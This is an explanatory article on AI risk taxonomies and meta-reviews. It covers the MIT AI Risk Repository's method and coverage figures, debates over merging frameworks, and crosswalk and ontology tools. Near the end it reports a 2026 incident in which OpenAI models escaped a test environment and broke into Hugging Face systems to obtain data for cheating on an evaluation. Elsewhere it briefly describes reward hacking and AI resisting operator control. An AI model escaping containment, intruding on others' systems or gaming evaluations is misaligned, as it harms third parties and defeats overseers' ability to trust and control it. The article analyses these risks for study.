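# AI risk taxonomies and meta-reviews: whether merging risk frameworks improves risk management

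## What AI risk taxonomies and meta-reviews are

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence, or their causes, into categories. Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of them, most after 2020. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a much-cited taxonomy that divides the risks of language models into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from the way people interact with computers; and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

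"Risk framework" is the wider term, covering any published document that lists or classifies AI risks, with or without steps for managing them. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released in 2025, includes such steps. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), it has six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Its taxonomy (misuse, loss of control, accidents, systemic risks) is only part of the identification stage.

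A meta-review is a systematic review of existing taxonomies and frameworks that follows search and selection rules set in advance. An ordinary systematic review of AI in hiring would gather studies that measured discrimination, while a meta-review gathers documents that list discrimination as a risk. Its findings are therefore about what those documents list.

The most comprehensive meta-review so far is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database with two taxonomies of its own. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, maintain it with colleagues at the University of Queensland. They consider the field fragmented because schemes differ so much in words, scope and categories that nobody can compare results across them. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that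 a model may leak sensitive information from its training data and in another means that citizens should be free from government surveillance. The researchers propose consolidation, the merging of many taxonomies into one shared reference.

### Where a taxonomy fits in risk management

Risk management is a cycle of identifying, analysing, ranking, treating and monitoring risks. *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, is a general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organizations of any size or sector. It follows the same cycle, but an organization first settles its scope and its criteria for judging risk. Ranking happens at the evaluation stage, and the organization reviews the outcome as well as monitoring it.

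Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. A taxonomy helps staff identify the risks. They have probably already thought of "false or misleading information", but the list may also alert them to "unequal performance across groups". To analyze the risks, someone has to find out how often this chatbot gives wrong advice about doses, to which patients, and how badly a wrong answer would hurt them. To rank the risks, the hospital needs those estimates and a view of how much harm it will accept. Treatment might mean having a pharmacist check certain answers, and monitoring might mean counting errors after launch. A category name provides none of this, but it gives the hospital a heading for filing test results and incidents later.

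Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". It is also geared towards identifying risks, because they excluded documents about how to assess risks and kept those that classify them. They added this rule after registering the study's protocol, to retain only the most relevant documents. Neil Thompson, who heads MIT FutureTech, described the Repository in an MIT CSAIL announcement as a "comprehensive checklist" to start from, with expert ranking to follow.

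MIT's researchers have since built separate resources for the other stages. They used a survey to rank the risks, which MIT Sloan describes in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. For treatment, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database lists more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks and labels each measure with the stage of risk management it supports. An incident tracker records reported harms.

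### How the MIT team built the Repository

This account of the method comes from the builders, who have published their data, but no outside group has audited their coding. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that contained a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed references and citations and asked experts to suggest missing documents. These steps produced 17,288 unique records.

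Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped once the last 50 records included nothing relevant and they had met other conditions on the amount screened, which left 9,343 records unscreened. The reviewers had picked four key papers in advance to check the procedure, and it visibly failed once, when the program's first model ranked one of these papers several thousand places further down the queue. A second model placed it among the first two records, and after that the reviewers found nothing new.

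They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following references and citations, and 9 from experts, so a keyword search alone would have missed about half of them. The team excluded documents about a single sector, a single category of risk or a single AI tool, so the Repository does not include, for example, a taxonomy of risks in medical diagnostics.

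Five authors then copied the risks out of the documents. Each database entry records a category or subcategory from one document, with its original wording and page number. If ten frameworks each list privacy, the database holds at least ten privacy entries. The Repository's well-known totals therefore count mentions, and the number of distinct risks is much smaller.

The team classified the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the existing scheme that best suits their purpose and try to sort all the material into it. They then revise the scheme based on what does not fit and sort again, until the categories stop changing. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, but the initial scheme acts as a "lens" on everything that follows, a drawback that Slattery and colleagues acknowledge.

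They needed two starting schemes because some documents classified causes, with categories like "humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others classified hazards and harms, with categories like "noisy training data". Categories of one kind did not fit into a scheme built for the other.

#### The Causal Taxonomy

For causes the team began with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, and revised it over three rounds. The resulting Causal Taxonomy gives each risk one value on each of three variables:

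- **Entity**: a human, an AI system, or other. The choice of poor training data counts as human; the generation of harmful content counts as AI.
- **Intent**: intentional, unintentional, or other. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, as when someone programs an AI system to deceive.
- **Timing**: pre-deployment, post-deployment, or other, where deployment means that end users, and not only developers, are using the product.

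Using a language model to write fake news for political gain would count as a human, intentional and post-deployment risk. This combination was the most common in the April 2025 version, at 18% of the risks. Unintentional acts of AI systems after deployment were second, at 15%.

In the same version, coders classified 20% of the risks as "other" for entity, 25% for timing and 31% for intent, often because the source had not said who or what would cause the harm. They followed the wording of each document and did not guess at what its authors meant. The percentages therefore record how authors attribute risks, not how AI harms actually occur.

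#### The Domain Taxonomy

The team began with Weidinger and colleagues' scheme for classifying harms. Failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on their security, and the effects of competition and weak governance did not fit into it, so the team expanded the scheme to seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
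| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
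| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and worse employment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

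The domains overlap. Disinformation that someone makes with AI fits equally well under misinformation and malicious use, for example. In such cases, the coder picked the single most relevant category. Usually one person coded each risk and took doubtful cases to the team.

#### Versions and classification rates

The team treats the Repository as a living database and adds documents that authors, experts and members of the public suggest.

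| Version | Documents | Risk entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (August 2024) | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2 (December 2024) | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 (April 2025) | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 (December 2025; article in the journal *Patterns*, March 2026) | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The subdomain added in version 3 covers multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another. The version log is not quite consistent, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported adding about 200 categories in version 4, while the published totals differ by 113.

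*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; preprint revised April 2025) classifies 1,390 of its 1,612 entries (86%) in the Causal Taxonomy and 1,409 (87%) in the Domain Taxonomy. Of the 222 entries left out of the Causal Taxonomy, 135 gave too little information and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk. One document, for example, listed "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. The classification rates were the same for the 1,725 entries of 2026.

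Those figures are respectable for such mixed material, but they are a weak test of the taxonomies because the people who sorted the entries had already adjusted the categories until entries of this kind would fit. Slattery and colleagues report that they have not run a formal validation study with independent users, so it is still unknown whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same category.

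### Why there are so many schemes

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that what passes for objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. The documents in the Repository support this argument at least in that they reflect very different choices.

The 65 documents in the April 2025 version came from different kinds of organizations and covered different kinds of AI. Thirty-five had a corresponding author at a university, 15 had one at a company, and the other 15 came from governments, international bodies and non-governmental organizations. The United States had the most documents with 18, followed by the United Kingdom with 11, China with 9 and Germany with 8. Eleven documents dealt with large language models, nine with generative AI, eight with general-purpose AI and four with artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system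 as capable as people across most tasks), while 26 did not define the kind of AI they meant.

A taxonomy's purpose affects its scope even more. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify only events that kill all or almost all humans, and they hope that publishing these scenarios will build public support for preventing them. Coghlan and Parker (2023) classify harms to nonhuman animals. A report from MITRE, an American research organization, sorts 135 real incidents with chatbots and links the risks to measures against them. These lists serve different purposes, so there is little reason to treat the differences between them as errors.

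Schemes also differ because of law and policy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) include a profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with actions that follow the institute's risk management framework (govern, map, measure, manage). The same update added a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which separates risks inherent in AI from risks in its applications. It also added AIR 2024, in which Zeng and colleagues derived more than 300 categories from regulations in the United States, the European Union and China and the policies of 16 AI developers.

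Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined "risk", and their definitions varied. Most combined the probability of a harm with its severity, but Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) multiplied hazard by exposure by vulnerability, and Steimers and Schneider (2022) defined risk as "the impact of uncertainty on objectives". Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition, a dangerous system to which nobody is exposed poses no risk. Following the Society for Risk Analysis, the Repository defines risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This definition requires no estimate of probability or severity, which suits a catalogue and makes it easy for an item to be included.

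The methods used in the 65 documents did little to make their categories consistent. Twenty relied on a narrative review, in which authors choose which earlier work to discuss and so have no particular reason to arrive at the same categories as other authors. Seven used systematic reviews, seven used expert consultations, and 25 did not describe their method in any detail.

### Two questions and three views

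*Naming the unseen*, by a contributor to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), calls the Repository a "meta-framework" that brings order to a fragmented field by synthesizing existing work. But the Repository also added two new taxonomies to that field. Does merging reduce fragmentation, or does it add another framework? If the merged list is as complete as its makers hope, does it change how anyone manages risk?

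Slattery and colleagues argue that a merged reference gives everyone a common vocabulary and fills gaps in narrower schemes, since the average framework mentions only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Defenders of plurality would keep several taxonomies, each for its own purpose, and link them where possible with crosswalks, which are tables that match the categories of one scheme to those of another. Critics of list-making answer that naming risks is not managing them, and that operationalization, the work of turning a named risk into a test, a measured value, a severity rating and a decision, is scarce.

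## The view that a merged reference closes gaps

Slattery and colleagues argue for a merged reference in four steps:

1. Authors use the same words for different problems.
2. Each framework mentions only a minority of the known risks.
3. Anyone who relies on a single framework inherits its gaps, probably without noticing.
4. A merged list, in which every risk has a code from one shared scheme, fills the gaps and lets people compare frameworks.

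Practitioners have made much the same case. In the IAPP article, two lawyers write that the wealth of frameworks can leave professionals "more confused than confident". Overlapping terms and inconsistent categories make it hard to compare risks, decide which to deal with first, or match a company's practices to what regulators expect. In 2022 the EU-US Trade and Technology Council also called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for the two sides' approaches to AI risk management to work together.

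### One word for several problems, and several words for one

The first step in this argument, that a merged reference shows where frameworks differ, is the easiest to accept. For example, the Domain Taxonomy separates two meanings of "privacy". It puts a leak of training data under compromise of privacy, and government surveillance under malicious use, together with disinformation. Someone who compares two frameworks by their codes in the taxonomy can then see at once that they cover different risks, even if both use the word "privacy".

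Different problems can also be mistaken for one. In their 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues list "Goodhart's law", "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "mesa-optimization" as four names for one phenomenon, in which an AI system optimizes a measured stand-in for what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt might cover its own camera. That description roughly fits the first three terms, but mesa-optimization means that training has produced a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal the designers trained it on. A developer would address the robot's problem by changing how it earns points. Finding out what goal a model has picked up during training is a different and probably much harder job. Merging the terms would simplify the vocabulary but hide a distinction that matters to the people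 working on these problems.

### How much one framework covers

The second step rests on coverage, the share of the Repository's subdomains that a framework mentions. MIT CSAIL reported the first figures in 2024, when the Repository had 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned 34% of them, and nearly a quarter of the frameworks mentioned less than 20%. The highest coverage was 70%, in a study of advanced AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In the April 2025 version, the average framework mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, still about a third. The lowest coverage was 2 subdomains, and the highest had risen to 19, or 79%.

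Peter Slattery, who leads the project, said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024) that the risks "didn't overlap as much as I had expected". In 2024, 63% of the frameworks mentioned unfair discrimination, 61% mentioned privacy and 59% mentioned lack of capability or robustness. But only 12% mentioned competitive dynamics, and 2% (a single document) mentioned the welfare and rights of AI systems.

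Two of the frameworks show what a reader gains from a merged list. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers ways AI could cause a disaster. Vidgen and colleagues (2024) describe a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests chatbots for hazardous answers. Slattery and colleagues found six subdomains in each paper. The table lists eight subdomains and shows which of the two papers Slattery and colleagues cite when describing each one.

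| Subdomain | Hendrycks and colleagues | Vidgen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | | yes |
| Compromise of privacy | | yes |
| False or misleading information | | yes |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | yes | yes |
| Competitive dynamics | yes | |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | yes | |
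| Dangerous capabilities | yes | |

Each paper covers five of the eight, and two appear in both, so together they cover all eight. Hendrycks and colleagues don't cover the chatbot that gives wrong financial advice or reveals personal details, while Vidgen and colleagues don't cover the developers who cut corners to win a race or the system that resists its operators' control.

Reading both would still leave gaps, because two frameworks with six subdomains each can cover at most half of the 24. The hospital with the medicines chatbot would find the risk of misleading advice in one of these papers, but Slattery and colleagues cite neither for unequal performance across groups.

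### What the coverage figures measure

The reviewers produced these figures by measuring each framework against categories they had built from the same frameworks. A score of 100% would mean that a document mentions everything the other documents mention, at the level of detail the reviewers chose. It would not show what share of the real risks of AI the document covers, because nobody knows how many there are.

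The finding that the average framework covers about a third of AI risks depends heavily on how finely those risks are divided. MIT CSAIL also gave the share of frameworks that touch on each of the seven broad domains, from 76% for system safety and failures down to 41% for human-computer interaction. These shares add up to an average of 4.4 domains per framework, so the same documents cover 63% of the domains on average but only 34% of the subdomains.

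A framework's score also depends on how the reviewers divide up the risks. When the team added a subdomain for multi-agent risks, which 5% of the documents mention, a framework with eight subdomains fell from 35% to 33% even though its text hadn't changed. The reviewers split misinformation into two subdomains and system safety into six, so a thorough document about misinformation alone would score 8%, while one that names six kinds of system failure in passing would score 25%. The team also started from a DeepMind taxonomy, and the top scorer in 2024, which came from the same company, may have done well partly because it divided up the subject in a similar way.

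Even so, the second step of the argument holds in a weaker form. The average framework still omits between two and three of the seven broad domains, and dividing risks into narrow categories cannot explain that. The figures are good evidence that frameworks differ from one another, but they provide no evidence of how much of the full range of risks any framework covers.

A better test would compare the categories with a list made from other material. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using a taxonomy built from 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model, given no existing taxonomy, extracted short concepts from summaries of the posts, merged the duplicates and sorted the 20,000 most common into a hierarchy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Two researchers then checked the Reddit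 taxonomy against the 24 MIT subdomains. It fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3.

Ordinary users' complaints covered 21 of MIT's subdomains, at least in part. The missing subdomains were abstract ones, such as AI welfare and the concentration of power, which Reddit users wrote about too rarely to form a category. The overlap is some reassurance that MIT's categories are more than an artefact of the literature, but the test is not fully independent because the language model was probably trained on much of that literature.

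### Gaps by oversight and gaps by choice

The third step, that readers inherit the gaps of whatever they read, assumes that the gaps are oversights, but often they are choices. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's April 2025 policy with the 24 subdomains. (Saeri also helped build the Repository.) The policy gives priority to testing for help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. By the paper's count, this leaves 21 subdomains without priority. Three of these get some research but no systematic testing, so a more generous reader could credit OpenAI with addressing six subdomains.

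OpenAI had explained that it picked risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. It defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An insulting chatbot falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI doesn't need a database to know about that risk. The company also presents the policy as one component of a larger "safety stack", so a risk missing from this document may appear in another.

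Slattery and colleagues suggest that, without a canonical set of risks, developers are more likely to publish safety plans that omit many of them. They cite Anthropic's 2023 plan and Google DeepMind's 2024 plan. Google DeepMind's plan fits this argument poorly. The company's researchers had written the framework with the widest coverage in the 2024 analysis, so ignorance of the other risks can hardly explain why its plan was narrow.

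Overlooking a risk is more plausible for people who have less expertise in-house or whose job requires them to look everywhere. Soroush Pour, who runs the testing company Harmony Intelligence and collaborated on the Repository, told MIT CSAIL that without a comprehensive database testers may miss a risk "by simply not being aware of it". Taniel Yusef of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, said that studies of AI in weapons and military decision support are hard to find and that the Repository helps. This endorsement is slightly odd, because the team excluded documents about a single sector. Slattery warns that people who read only one or two sources "potentially" have blind spots. These people know the field and their testimony is believable, but it does not show how many organizations consult only one framework.

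A merged list is still useful when a gap is deliberate. Coggins and colleagues could name the 21 subdomains because someone had listed them, and a critic can now ask OpenAI about any of them, though OpenAI may well have a good answer.

### What a merged list inherits

The fourth step, that merging removes the gaps, is true only of gaps that at least one source fills. The merged reference keeps the sources' repetition and shared errors, and it still lacks whatever they all leave out.

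Repetition is the least serious of these, and matters only to readers who take the number of entries as a sign of how widely experts share a concern. Weidinger led three of the 65 documents and Wirtz led two, so some teams are counted more than once.

Errors are harder to spot. Slattery and colleagues note that coders who follow a document's wording can record the wrong cause. An author who blames developers for a biased system may still write "the model generates" biased text, and the database then lists an AI system as the cause. Slattery and colleagues also warn that including a risk does not mean endorsing its original framing.

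Omissions that the sources share are the real difficulty, because nothing inside the database can reveal them. Slattery and colleagues concede the point: most of their documents did not review earlier work systematically, which makes it more likely that the Repository has missed what they missed. The Reddit study gives an idea of what such omissions look like. Rowe and colleagues found four harms that they could not find in the MIT taxonomy:

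- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay
- the use of people's data for training without their consent
- the extra work that falls on staff when employers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion

A coder could file most of these harms somewhere, so it is too strong to say they are absent. Grief over a companion is close to the emotional dependence that MIT's team put under overreliance, and the harms to gig workers fit under worse employment. But a manager who read only the names of the 24 subdomains would be unlikely to think of any of these harms. Reddit is also a biased source. Its users are younger, more often male, more often American and better educated than the public, and 45% of the posts in the dataset were at least partly expressions of general frustration with a product.

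MIT's taxonomy of the measures that organizations take against AI risks is a parallel case. Researchers first built it in the same way as the Repository, by collecting 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and sorting them into four categories with 23 subcategories. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) looks instead at what organizations did after real incidents, and it adds four categories and nine subcategories to fit these responses. Doubling the number of top-level categories is a large correction, and a list of risks made by the same method would probably need at least some correction too.

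The builders respond by continuing to add documents, and they have begun to include this kind of material. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the nine frameworks in version 4 include a taxonomy that Li and colleagues based on 499 reported incidents with generative AI. Others cover robots and AI agents that carry out scientific research. None of the nine led to a new subdomain, probably both because the list is nearly complete at this level of detail and because categories as broad as "lack of capability or robustness" can fit almost any risk.

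### Comparison through shared codes

The fourth step is also meant to allow comparison, and the merged reference has made some comparison possible. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a website, launched in 2026, where users can pick a subdomain and see its risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT's researchers and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have mapped more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents to a set of taxonomies, including one of AI risks. With separate schemes, someone would have to match the categories of every pair by hand before checking which risks get little or no coverage in law.

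Such comparisons are only as good as the codes. The subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes students who pass off AI-written essays as their own, criminals who clone a relative's voice to ask for money, and people who make humiliating sexual images of others. Two frameworks can therefore both get a tick for this subdomain without sharing a single concern. This is the same problem as with "privacy", one level down. Users can check the original wording in the database, but a chart of ticks doesn't prompt them to.

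Slattery and colleagues think the Repository can reduce "illusory disagreements", in which people argue only because they use words differently. They do not expect everyone to accept it, or expect it to settle how best to categorize risks or which to prioritize. Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most audiences would need to modify it before it was useful to them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls the Repository "a map of the territory" because it does not show how to measure any of the risks.

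The MIT team also hopes that researchers will develop the Repository into something like the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) or O*NET, the US government's standard system for describing occupations. Both let researchers combine data that thousands of people collected separately, which is why a common scheme is worth having. The Repository is still far from doing this. Doctors and statisticians attach ICD codes to illnesses and deaths, so countries can compare how many people die of a disease. The Repository's main database attaches codes to passages in documents, and only the newer work on incidents comes close to counting cases. The World Health Organization maintains the ICD and its member states use it to report deaths, whereas nobody has to use MIT's codes. The ICD also has not replaced every other scheme in medicine. American psychiatrists still have their own manual of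 mental disorders, which lists the matching ICD code beside each diagnosis.

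## The view that several taxonomies should remain, linked where possible

Some people want several AI risk taxonomies to coexist, as psychiatry's manual does with the ICD, and some of them came to this view after trying to merge the taxonomies themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would count as intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, advise companies and governments on setting these thresholds. They first had to decide which risks the thresholds should cover, so they tried to compile the existing taxonomies into an exhaustive one, and also tried picking risks from collections such as the MIT Repository.

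They eventually abandoned the search for an "elusive universal taxonomy" and settled on eight categories that suited their purpose, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. By then they had come to think that the differences between taxonomies were "not necessarily a shortcoming".

### One hallucination, four risks

Raman and colleagues explain these differences with three terms from sociological research on risk. A *risk object* is a source of danger, such as a model's capability or flaw. An *object at risk* is something people value that the danger could damage, such as lives, property or livelihoods. A *risk actor* is a person or organization with a stake in the risk, such as a developer, regulator or user. Two risk actors can look at the same risk object and worry about different objects at risk. If each writes a taxonomy, they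 will probably put that risk object under different headings.

Their example is hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible but false statements. The table lists the four concerns they describe and adds the nearest subdomain in MIT's taxonomy.

| Risk actor | Concern about hallucination | Nearest MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Customers may avoid the model, and the brand may suffer | Lack of capability or robustness |
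| Company that builds a product on the model | The developer has not disclosed the training data, so it is hard to adapt the model reliably | Lack of transparency or interpretability |
| User | The user may rely too heavily on what the model produces | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| News organization | False content may spoil public information and weaken trust in institutions | Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |

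A merged taxonomy can evidently include most of these concerns, though not a damaged brand, so the example does not show that merging is impossible. But merging spreads one flaw across three of MIT's seven domains, so a company that looks under transparency will not find what worries the news organization.

The argument is stronger on how much harm people will accept. Raman and colleagues think that intolerable harm begins well below the highest tiers in developers' own safety frameworks, and they suspect that regulators would choose yet another threshold. Citing the sociologists von Scheve and Lange (2023), they add that decision-makers see a potential harm as a risk, while the people affected by the decision see it as a danger. But these are disagreements about thresholds, and people can disagree about a threshold while using the same name for the risk. The Berkeley argument is therefore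 a stronger case against a shared ranking of risks than against a shared vocabulary.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge the "immense benefits" of a standardized taxonomy, which would make risk assessments and reports more uniform and easier to compare. They would want it to reflect national, cultural and organizational attitudes to risk as well as the literature. One taxonomy probably could not do that for every country unless it only named the risks and left each country to judge them.

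Their own list shows how much depends on the people consulted. A November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After a workshop with outside experts and a new draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the team added harms that build up slowly, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses.

### Whose purposes the headings serve

Domino and Weedon worry more about the headings themselves, arguing that a taxonomy centred on AI systems steers people towards technical safeguards and away from rights, accountability and remedies for those harmed. They add that companies write taxonomies to meet their own needs, such as conforming to regulation, and that publishing these taxonomies can influence which risks the public takes seriously. IBM's AI Risk Atlas is one of their examples.

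They illustrate the problem with an incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data for cheating on an evaluation. Press reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation treated governance as outside its scope but described several human design decisions that had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May.

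MIT's taxonomy has a heading for each reading of this incident. Someone who files it under "AI pursuing its own goals" will look for stronger containment or better training, while someone who files it under "governance failure" is more likely to ask who approved the test and what OpenAI owes Hugging Face. Since MIT's coders pick a single category for each risk, one of these readings would not be counted. The incident is still weak evidence about taxonomies, because Domino and Weedon describe news coverage and company statements but do not show that any taxonomy influenced either. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related prediction that AI risk management, on its current path, will favour practices that suit large technology companies and their technical experts.

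If every taxonomy reflects its makers' purposes, keeping several at least leaves room for one that starts from the people harmed. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues set out to write one in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024). They object that existing taxonomies "reflect the goals and biases of their creators" and mostly cater to practitioners and governments. More than 25 volunteers drew on over 1,500 recorded incidents and issues. They tested draft categories by having several people classify the same cases, and revised the definitions where the classifications differed.

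The UN AI Advisory Body (2023), in its interim report *Governing AI for Humanity*, called developing "a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time" a "fool's errand". Abercrombie and colleagues reply that a clear general taxonomy is still necessary, partly so that citizens can recognize and report harms. The UN objection counts against any plan to settle on one list and stop revising it, but it has little force against the MIT team, who keep adding documents and have never claimed to be finished.

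### What a crosswalk records

Linking taxonomies is a compromise between having a single taxonomy and having dozens of unconnected ones. A crosswalk that listed only which categories correspond would repeat the problem with "privacy", so a useful one also includes how closely they match.

The usual vocabulary for linking taxonomies comes from the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for sharing and linking taxonomies, thesauri and library classifications on the web (Miles and Bechhofer, 2009). IBM uses the SKOS match types in AI Atlas Nexus (originally Risk Atlas Nexus), a set of open-source tools that links its own AI Risk Atlas to other taxonomies. IBM's records held 556 risks in November 2025.

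| Match | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | People can use either category in place of the other for a wide range of purposes | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" |
| Close | People can swap the categories for some purposes | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" |
| Broader | The other category contains this one | IBM's "evasion attack" falls within NIST's "information security" |
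| Narrower | This category contains the other one | NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" contains IBM's "harmful code generation" |
| Related | The categories have some connection, but neither replaces or contains the other | IBM's "toxic output" and MIT's "exposure to toxic content" |

(NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its categories here are those of its profile of generative AI risks.)

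Choosing between these types takes judgement, even for words that look like synonyms. NIST calls hallucination "confabulation", but HITRUST, an organization that certifies information security, treats the two as distinct. It lists confabulation as the threat because, in its view, hallucination is often a useful feature of systems that generate text partly at random. One competent person could therefore record the pair as an exact match and another as a close match.

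### Toxic output in IBM's Nexus

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) supports linking taxonomies because a company may want to adopt a new one after filing its systems and tests under an old one. A crosswalk lets the company keep its old headings and find the matching categories in the new taxonomy.

The Atlas groups risks by where they originate: in a model's inputs, during inference (while the model is running), in its outputs, or from non-technical causes. IBM has since added a group for AI agents. One of the output risks, "toxic output", covers hateful, abusive, profane and obscene content, including bullying. Nexus links it to 13 entries in other schemes, but only two are close matches, both of them NIST categories. NIST puts hateful content together with violent and dangerous content, and has a separate category for obscene, degrading or abusive content.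 IBM's category covers part of each, so it doesn't match either exactly.

These links let a firm that uses IBM's headings find measures attached to linked entries without reclassifying its risks. In IBM's demonstration, a search for measures against toxic output finds none, because nobody has attached any to IBM's entry for that risk. A search of the 13 linked entries finds 36 different measures, 33 from NIST and three from Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software.

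Some of the measures are only loosely relevant to an abusive chatbot. The three from Credo AI are controls for a different problem, content that incites violence or explains how to commit a crime. One of NIST's is a long list of factors to consider when sorting generative AI systems into risk tiers. Someone who knows the chatbot has to choose among the measures the search returns.

The links also need checking. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* says that each row of a crosswalk file records two categories, the type of match, the author, the date and the method used to make the match. People can write the rows by hand, or software can propose them by comparing the descriptions numerically or by asking a language model whether two risks are related. IBM calls human verification of the finished files "essential", but Nexus still lists the NIST category for dangerous content and Credo AI's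 category for violent content as both a close match and a merely related one.

Nexus also lets users add their own taxonomies, which is its best support for keeping several in use. The hospital with the medicines chatbot could keep the headings its pharmacists already know and link them to NIST's. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. After a user describes the chatbot, a language model proposes risks from the chosen taxonomy. If the user selects "confabulation", the tool shows NIST's definition, along with controls, benchmarks and related risks in other taxonomies. The IBM team reports more than 5,700 visits to the online version and positive informal feedback, which is evidence of some interest but not of better risk management.

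### A shared structure for the EU AI Act

While a crosswalk matches names, an ontology in computing is a model of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them that software can process. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) describe two ontologies they built for the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation, and update this information whenever the system changes.

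The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) provides a structure for describing an AI use case and its risks. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) provides the terms, which the team drew from the Act and from ISO standards. For the hospital's chatbot, an entry might list outdated dosing data as the source, wrong advice as the risk, a double dose as the consequence, poisoning as the impact and a pharmacist's check as the control. This partly answers the Berkeley objection, because the hospital and the developer can start from the same source and record different consequences, which a plain list of risk names does not allow.

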